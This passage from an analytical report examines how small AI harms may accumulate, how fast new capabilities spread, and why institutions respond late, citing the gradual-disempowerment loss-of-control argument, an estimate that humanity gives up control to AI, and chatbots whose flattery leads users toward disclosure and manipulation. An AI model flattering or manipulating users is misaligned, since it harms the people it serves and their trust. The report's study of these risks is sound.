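Deciding what to include has caused constant dispute. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025. That year the Supreme Court ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. Canadian law has moved the other way. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a court found that the province had breached a treaty with the Blueberry River First Nations by allowing so much industrial development that they could no longer meaningfully hunt, fish and trap, although no single permit had caused the breach.

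Two features of environmental assessment are missing for AI. The first is an agreed measure, since biologists can count salmon but nobody has an agreed way to measure social resilience. The second is a permit process. An official can add up the effects of a dam when it needs a permit, but nobody approves each decision to use a chatbot. Kasirzadeh makes the related criticism that AI governance has separate frameworks for ethical, catastrophic and existential risks, and that harms that none of them covers can build up.

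### A toy model of resilience

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the balance between damage and repair. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a society has a stock of resilience that stands at 100 and cannot go higher. It recovers up to 5 points a year, and the society fails if the stock falls to 60. Each harm costs 0.6 points a year:

yearly change = 5 − 0.6 × number of harms

With eight harms, the stock never falls, because it recovers 5 points a year and the harms remove only 4.8. Ten harms remove 6 points a year, so the stock falls by 1 point a year and reaches 60 after 40 years. Twenty harms remove 12 points a year, so the stock falls by 7 points a year and reaches 60 in under 6 years. Doubling the harms from ten to twenty makes failure come seven times sooner because recovery offsets most of the damage from the first ten and none of the damage from the next ten.

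Interactions can be added by letting every pair of harms cost a further 0.02 points a year:

| Harms | Years to failure, simple sum | Years to failure, with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | never |
| 8 | never | 111 |
| 10 | 40 | 21 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The eight harms that did not cause failure on their own now do, though slowly. Kasirzadeh also expects the capacity for correction to shrink as damage builds up. If recovery is 5 per cent of the remaining stock each year, ten harms cause failure in about 22 years even without interactions.

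A shock that removes 15 points does no lasting damage to a society with few harms. With ten harms and the original rules, the same shock in year 10 makes the society fail in year 25 instead of year 40. If the shock comes after year 25, the society fails at once.

The model also connects accumulation to response time. If institutions need six years to find a measure that works, they have plenty of time with ten harms, when the stock is still at 94, but are too late with twenty.

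Real societies have no single stock of resilience, and the threshold of 60 is arbitrary. If the threshold were 30, ten harms would take 70 years to reach it and twenty would take 10 years. The model therefore cannot predict when anything will fail, but it shows that doing so would require measuring the rate of damage, the rate of repair and the distance to the threshold.

### Gradual disempowerment

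*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way small changes could end badly. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they could lose their effect if AI takes over the work that makes people necessary.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to companies that don't. Automation can have an effect even before it happens, because neither employers nor students want to invest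 in skills that a machine may soon have.

Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural change to evolution. Ideas spread from person to person, and an idea that destroys the community holding it usually disappears with that community, which has limited how harmful ideas can become. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange material among themselves could keep an idea circulating without people. They could also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to develop the kind of caution they slowly learned with spam emails.

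States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers who mistreat the population risk losing revenue, and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to respond to their demands. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it.

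The three systems may fail to correct one another. For example, the state could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then keep their spending power but depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Influence between the systems can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. The same incentive to replace people operates in all three systems, so when one needs correcting, the others may have the same problem.

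This is a structural risk, because it comes from incentives and needs no misuse or malfunction. Unlike the risk in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, it needs no triggering event, and many of the steps would be improvements. Both differences affect how to measure it. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer while they lose influence over what the economy produces. They struggle to afford land, energy or food only in the absolute version. A model that counts harms would miss the relative version.

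*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both ideas in one class, "gradual loss of control", which it describes as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. It places much of the remedy after AI development, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Preparedness is therefore central, because a developer can fix one model's behaviour without changing the incentives.

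### What social media can and cannot teach

Social media is the obvious precedent for a technology whose harms may come from daily use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws on it to argue that safety assessments neglect what it calls trajectories. A tester can find a single chatbot answer acceptable, but a hundred such answers may each confirm someone's suspicion that a friend is untrustworthy, until that person stops considering other explanations.

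Li and colleagues add that the combined effect of small failures depends on more than their number. Repeating a claim can make it more believable. Details that someone disclosed for separate purposes can reveal more when a system combines them. Order matters too, because a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the system.

The social media research they cite supports parts of this mechanism. Users who got approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Among adolescents, the association between social media use and well-being was positive for some, negative for others and close to zero for the rest, so an average could hide the negative associations.

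Li and colleagues say the analogy with social media gives researchers mechanisms to look for, but cannot prove that repeated AI use is harmful or that any harm would be as large. They hypothesize that chatbots have a tighter feedback loop than a news feed because they write each reply for one user and may remember earlier conversations. They also describe a path from flattery to disclosure to manipulation, but say that existing studies do not establish the whole path.

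### Young workers and the "Canaries" study

The most discussed measurement of a small, growing effect concerns jobs for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect.

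Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19 per cent, as reported earlier. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

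Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which makes the effect easy to overlook. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he worries about a labour market that maintains total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp", according to The Indian Express's *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The pattern resembles Kahn's railway. Each firm can save money by training fewer beginners and recruiting experienced staff from elsewhere, but if most firms do this, there will be too few experienced staff in ten years, a prediction the study did not test.

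Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the original findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can affect can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask also found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, and no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

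Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their gap survives an adjustment for remote work. They measured employment in a fixed set of firms, while Lambert and Schindler measured hiring and advertisements, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' gap shrinks when they adjust for education and is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to measure AI's effect.

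Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But in Canada, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 per cent) than in jobs that AI could more easily replace (from 3.2 to 3 per cent).

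The two explanations may also interact. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It suggests that remote work turned junior jobs into separate written tasks that AI could then take over. If so, estimating the two as separate effects would understate their combined effect. This is a plausible example of one change worsening another, but nobody has yet measured it.

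### Skills and relationships

A study of Polish doctors gives the clearest measurement of a lost skill. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, or about 60 fewer patients in every thousand.

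The study was observational and covered only three months before and after the change. Doctors did many more examinations in the second period, so tiredness could explain part of the fall, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from the others. If the finding holds, though, it shows how resilience can decline unnoticed, because the AI may make up for the lost skill while it is running. A software outage would then do more damage than it would have before the hospital bought the system.

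Evidence on relationships is thinner. Li and colleagues describe a three-week study in which repeated use of a flattering chatbot affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. They also describe a four-week randomised trial that found no significant differences in outcomes between kinds of chatbot conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. A few weeks is also a short time to look for harm that builds up over years.

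### Whether institutions will repair the damage

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that moves towards disaster without resisting. He argues that their feedback loops only reinforce the harm. People have resisted technologies that threatened them, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike demanded rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so he expects them to follow many different paths rather than decline uniformly.

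The objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of her hypothesis includes temporary recoveries, and in her account of surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and argue that these will lose their power. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. Their argument concerns a future in which AI can replace most labour, so today's successful strikes do not refute it.

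Jedlička's point is strong for the near term, because courts, journals and unions have already begun to respond to AI, and forecasts that ignore this will be too gloomy. But repair can be slow, as it was when workers' compensation laws arrived late. Resistance can also do damage, and Jedlička thinks violent conflict over AI is possible. He also warns of survivorship bias, meaning that past success at self-correction doesn't guarantee success with machines that think better than people do.

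### Whether the gains cancel the harms

Benefits accumulate too, so a list of harms alone can't show whether the total effect is positive or negative. Li and colleagues, for example, cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. In the toy model, ten benefits worth 0.2 points a year each would turn an annual loss of 1 point into a gain of 1 point, and the society with ten harms would never fail.

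Gains from AI help resilience only if they reach the places where the damage is. Faster drafting may save law firms money, but a tribunal gets more members only if a government pays for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that growth could even hide a loss of human influence. This is hard to test with ordinary statistics, so they propose new ones, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures would also suit slow change better than a crisis exercise, which usually tests a response over hours or days.

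### How likely the whole chain is

Nobody has published a well-supported probability for the full sequence from small harms to irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves probability for other work. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and quote one personal estimate for a path similar to theirs. In it, Andrew Critch gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. The quoted passage gives no calculation.

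The probability of the whole argument depends heavily on how likely each step is. Suppose there are five steps: the harms grow, they interact, they accumulate faster than they can be repaired, a shock occurs, and recovery is impossible. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 33 per cent. Existing evidence is not enough to tell which estimate is closer, because most of it concerns whether a few of the harms exist at all.

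The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the damage would be irreversible. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, and international links helped to distribute vaccines. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which humanity can recover from the catastrophe. That version needs fewer assumptions, and it is enough to justify watching whether harms are growing faster than institutions repair them.

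## How long a new capability takes to spread

Institutions can limit damage more easily when they know what is coming and use the time to prepare. A bank that learns in January what criminals will be able to do in December has eleven months to change its security checks. If the capability reaches everyone on the day it is demonstrated, the bank has no time to change them.

Estimates of the time available range from a few months to decades, largely because people measure the spread of AI to different kinds of user.

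### Voice cloning in four stages

A new capability typically passes through four stages: a leading laboratory demonstrates it, a company sells it, cheap or downloadable copies appear, and organisations build it into their work. Voice cloning went through the early stages quickly. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. Microsoft did not release it, but the start-up ElevenLabs opened a public cloning service that month. In February the journalist Joseph Cox described using that service to get past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account.

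In September 2023 another start-up, Coqui, released a voice-cloning model called XTTS that anyone could download. A company can suspend a customer who misuses its service, but it cannot take back a model people have downloaded.

OpenAI had developed similar voice-cloning technology in late 2022. In March 2024, 13 months after Cox published his test, it was still sharing the technology with only a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. It also recommended that banks stop using voices to identify customers. OpenAI's caution gave banks little extra time, because other companies had already released their tools.

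The last stage is slower and has no clear end. An insurer that wants synthetic voices on its phone line has to choose a supplier, get legal advice, connect the software to its customer records and train its staff.

The lead time from VALL-E was a few weeks if wide availability means a commercial service, and eight months if it means a downloadable copy. But Google researchers had cloned voices from a few seconds of speech in 2018, though less convincingly, and the lead time from that work was more than four years. Any figure for lead time depends on how good a capability must be before it counts.

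### The argument that society has decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did. Researchers may invent new methods suddenly, but these affect society only after companies turn them into products and people change how they work, and both steps take time.

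Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to test, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that can't help detect sepsis before the doctor does.

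Regulators add further checks, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. The Epic example also shows the limits of this protection, because the tool was already in hospitals when its failures came to light. Slow adoption helps only if someone uses the extra time to test the product.

Organisations also change slowly when safety is not at stake. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a company that adopts AI often has to work out for itself what its competitors have already learned.

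Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of figures that suggest AI is spreading unusually fast. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

Although hours of use are a good guide to productivity, they predict a tribunal's workload poorly, because a dismissed worker may need a chatbot for only one hour in their life to produce a claim.

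The essay presents slow change as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It adds that governments can regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise, and cites the limits placed on automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes. This example shows that institutions can learn from damage, but not that they can prevent it.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, addresses the worry that criminals and terrorists will use AI. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Someone who wants to attack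 a power grid needs a model good enough for that job, and can wait until it is cheap.

Keeping such a capability from everyone who might misuse it therefore gets harder each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent scarce material once a model is easy to copy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

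Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. She proposes using it to prepare, because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. For example, governments could help power and water companies strengthen their computer security, or stockpile protective equipment against an engineered disease. Software companies could use the newest models to build defences before attackers have equally good ones.

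A buffer can be lengthened from either end. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier. Because a good forecast may come before any demonstration, the buffer can be longer than the lead time:

adaptation buffer = lead time + warning before the demonstration

If a reliable forecast comes six months before a demonstration, a lead time of 12 months becomes a buffer of 18 months. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping meaningfully. If that buffer lasts a couple of years, it will end around 2027.

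She concedes that it may be too short. Somebody could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, with no warning. Several threats could also arrive together. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

Computer security may now be providing a test of how quickly organisations can adopt a new defence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026 American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They and companies including Apple, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz considered the facts still unclear. The warning will improve security only if many thousands of organisations replace their software before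 an attacker can break it.

### Measuring copies and users

The lag between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, is the nearest thing to a direct measure of lead time. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best models overall. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months. Capabilities take longer to reach home computers, because the largest open models need more than one expensive chip. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming chip matched the performance of leading models within about a year, which is faster than Toner's figure of a couple of years.

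These lags are based on scores on standard tests. Developers may train an open model to do well on such tests, so it can match a leading model's score and still be worse at a long, messy task such as breaking into a company's network. The lag for a particular crime may therefore be longer than the average, though it may be shorter if the crime needs only a modest model.

Figures on AI use differ mainly because they measure different things. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The bureau later asked about use in any business function, which nearly doubled the figure, so joining the two series in a chart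 would show a false jump in use.

The AI Index's figure of 88 per cent of organisations comes from a survey in which large companies are heavily represented. Most American firms are small, so the figure does not necessarily contradict the Census. None of these numbers distinguishes a firm that has reorganised its work around AI from one where a single employee uses a chatbot for emails.

AI capabilities can spread quickly when little has to change, as in programming. The share of projects with AI coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to research by Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Programmers can install an agent themselves and see within minutes whether its code runs. Hospital staff testing a diagnostic tool can't install it on their own or learn that quickly whether it works.

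### The pace of development

How fast new capabilities arrive is a separate question from how fast they spread. The most widely quoted measure of their arrival comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks requires three doublings, or 21 months at the old rate and less than 11 at the new one.

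The horizon is weak evidence of how well models do work that nobody can check automatically. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

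Records of real work show both fast progress and large gaps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, and that the difference is growing. His comparison uses an 80 per cent success rate, a stricter standard that suits work in which failure has serious consequences.

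### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The latest evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

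METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In the summary Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

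METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Other laboratories may have sped up less, or their unreleased models may be missing from the comparison, since METR had inside access only to Anthropic.

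Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Self-reports are unreliable, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain. But some of the difference between 12 and two may be real. If coding takes a few minutes but the experiment that follows still takes a week, the project finishes only slightly sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about the wider economy.

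METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a stronger forecast. According to a column in Daily Maverick, the group expects AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts are about capability, and employers could still take years to use such systems.

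Faster development does not always shorten lead time. Suppose that open models trail the leader by 10 points on an index and gain 10 points a year. A capability that the leader demonstrates today reaches open models in 12 months, or in six months if all developers double their pace. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will be 20 points ahead after a year, and a capability it demonstrates then will take two years to reach open models. METR's finding about a single company therefore does not show that lead time is shrinking, although a speedup at one company could spread to others because methods and staff often move between them.

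Secrecy can also shorten the warning institutions get, because a developer that keeps a capability private gives them more time only if it tells them what is coming. Much of the acceleration appears in models that Anthropic has not released. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The public learned of that judgement nearly four months later.

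### Slow organisations and fast individuals

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from organisations, which have to coordinate many people before they can use a new tool. Toner is concerned about attackers, who may need only a laptop and a working model. Both can be right about the same technology. For example, chatbots may take 20 years to transform the legal profession but lead to a large increase in legal claims within three years, because claimants do not have to reorganise anything to use them.

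This difference favours attackers over defenders. A Daily Maverick column reports that the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed intrusions in which AI agents assisted the attackers, some of them against operators of critical infrastructure. It also reports that Britain's cyber agency has seen a marked increase in such attacks since September, but gives no counts. Many of the weaknesses were already known. A company that has put off repairing an old system for years must now do so quickly, which is an organisational change.

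Individuals and criminals face limits too. A fraud ring needs a way to move stolen money without getting caught, and AI may not help much with that. Organisations can also change faster than their managers intend, because employees may use chatbots on their own phones without permission. How fast a capability spreads depends on how many people must agree before someone can use it, which varies within a single institution.

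### A hospital and a fraud office

Suppose that a laboratory demonstrates software that can hold a natural telephone conversation in any voice. A hospital could use it to call patients after surgery, and criminals could use it to impersonate a customer's relatives. The hospital has to prepare for mistakes in its own calls, such as missing the signs of an infection. The fraud office of a bank has to prepare for the criminals. The durations below are illustrative:

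| Step | Hospital (months) | Criminals (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a usable product or copy | 6 | 6 |
| Choosing and approving a supplier | 9 | 0 |
| Connecting it to patient records | 6 | 0 |
| Trial | 12 | 1 |
| Training staff and extending use | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 7 |

The lead time is six months in both cases, because it ends when the software becomes widely available. The hospital has another 39 months because it decides when to start using the software. If each institution needs 18 months to put safeguards in place, the hospital is ready 27 months early and the fraud office is 11 months late.

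Faster copying hurts the fraud office far more than the hospital. If a usable copy appears after three months instead of six, the fraud office loses three of its seven months, while the hospital loses three of its 45. The hospital could give up its advantage by skipping the trial, which would cut its time to 33 months and remove the step most likely to reveal a fault.

A criminal could also phone a ward at the hospital, imitating a consultant's voice, and ask for a patient's records. The hospital has the same seven months as the bank to prepare for that threat.

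## Why institutions respond late

In the voice-cloning example, the bank's fraud office needed 18 months to put safeguards in place but had only seven. Those 18 months include the time it takes to notice a problem, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, build what the decision requires, and enforce it. Different things delay each step, so a reform that speeds up one may do nothing for the others.

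### The steps of a response

People notice a problem late when nobody measures the right thing. Sayash Kapoor gives an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Testers of AI agents used to check only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made before reaching that result.

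Institutions are slow to diagnose a problem that has several possible causes. American judges can count self-represented lawsuits, but they cannot easily tell how many are due to chatbots and how many to household debt, and a rule about AI drafting would not address the ones caused by debt.

Decisions take time because people with different interests have to agree, and the law often requires them to consult the public first. Australia's Fair Work Commission took five months to move from draft to final guidance on AI. Building capacity means hiring and training staff, writing technical standards and buying software. Enforcement requires people who can find breaches and have the power to act on them.

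Response time covers every step after noticing, so passing a law doesn't stop the clock:

response time = diagnosis + decision + building + enforcement

Suppose the fraud office spends two months on diagnosis, five on the decision, nine on building and two on enforcement. It finishes 11 months late. Even if its managers had decided as soon as the diagnosis was done, it would have finished six months late.

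### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to choose among possible responses by describing harm as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI systems act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later steps.

Their running example is spear phishing, sending fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to email an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into the company's computers, and sells secret designs to a foreign state.

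*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments could make punishment more likely. *Defence* aims to stop the emails from working once they arrive. The manufacturer could train staff to recognise them, install software that flags suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after a break-in. The manufacturer could keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it bought. A foreign state may also need experts to make sense of stolen documents, so the government could give those experts reasons not to help.

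These measures reinforce one another, because the expected loss is a product:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

Suppose criminals send 1,000 emails, 1 per cent succeed, and each success causes a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $2 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these numbers, it falls to $250,000. But if AI then lets criminals send ten times as many emails, it rises to $2.5 million, more than before anyone adapted. A single theft of weapon designs could still matter more than the average loss.

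Bernardi and colleagues say society has to adapt in a repeating cycle. People identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The arms manufacturer might learn from other companies' incident reports that AI-written emails are fooling engineers. It could test training in one department and approval rules in another, then adopt whichever prevents more break-ins per dollar. It would check again a year later, since criminals will have changed their methods.

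The cycle can stall at any point. Bernardi and colleagues list three obstacles to carrying out a response even when some people know what to do: other people have not understood the problem, organisations lack money or skills, and countries fail to coordinate. For example, the manufacturer's security team may know what it needs but be unable to convince the board, a small supplier with access to the same designs may have no security team, and the criminal may live in a country that will not prosecute.

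Bernardi and colleagues point to smoking as a case in which society took decades to act on a danger that people already understood. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. Britain took smaller steps in between, such as banning cigarette advertisements on television. Tobacco companies fought many of the measures, so the delay was partly due to opposition, not only to slow administration. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to be harder in one respect, because it often causes harm less directly than cigarettes do.

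Their framework helps people think of options, but they do not claim that any measure is worth its cost. It also gives little guidance on who should act, and many responses fail at that step.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union recognized the need to regulate AI early, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the delay came in agreeing on the rules and building the capacity to enforce them.

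| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 80 |
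| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 88 |

The Act applies in phases, so parts of it were in force long before the end of the table (CMS, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems are those used in fields such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Their developers originally had until August 2026 to comply, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave them 16 more months. AI components of certain large government databases have until 31 December 2030, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

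For stand-alone systems, the building period is now 40 months, as long as the EU took to decide. Companies cannot comply with a duty until they know what it means in practice, and the guidance they needed was late. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss notes that new draft guidelines came out around the time of the Omnibus, in July. Technical standards were also behind schedule. The Commission first proposed making the new deadlines depend on when this material was ready, but the final law has fixed dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

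In the 64 months from the proposal to August 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would have doubled about 12.5 times, growing about 5,600-fold, if it doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. Seven months is METR's older estimate of the doubling time, and four months is closer to recent estimates. Neither rate held for the whole period, but seven months throughout would have given about nine doublings, or 560-fold growth, and four months would have given 16, or about 65,500-fold growth.

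This count suggests that anyone who wrote a rule in 2021 around the abilities of particular systems would have had to rewrite it. It does not prove that the Act is out of date, because task length mostly measures how well AI does technical work, and many of the Act's rules do not depend on that. An employer can reject applicants unfairly with software from 2021, for example, and the duty to test that software is as useful now as it was then. The count also does not show that harm grew by the same factor.

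### Who pays for preparation

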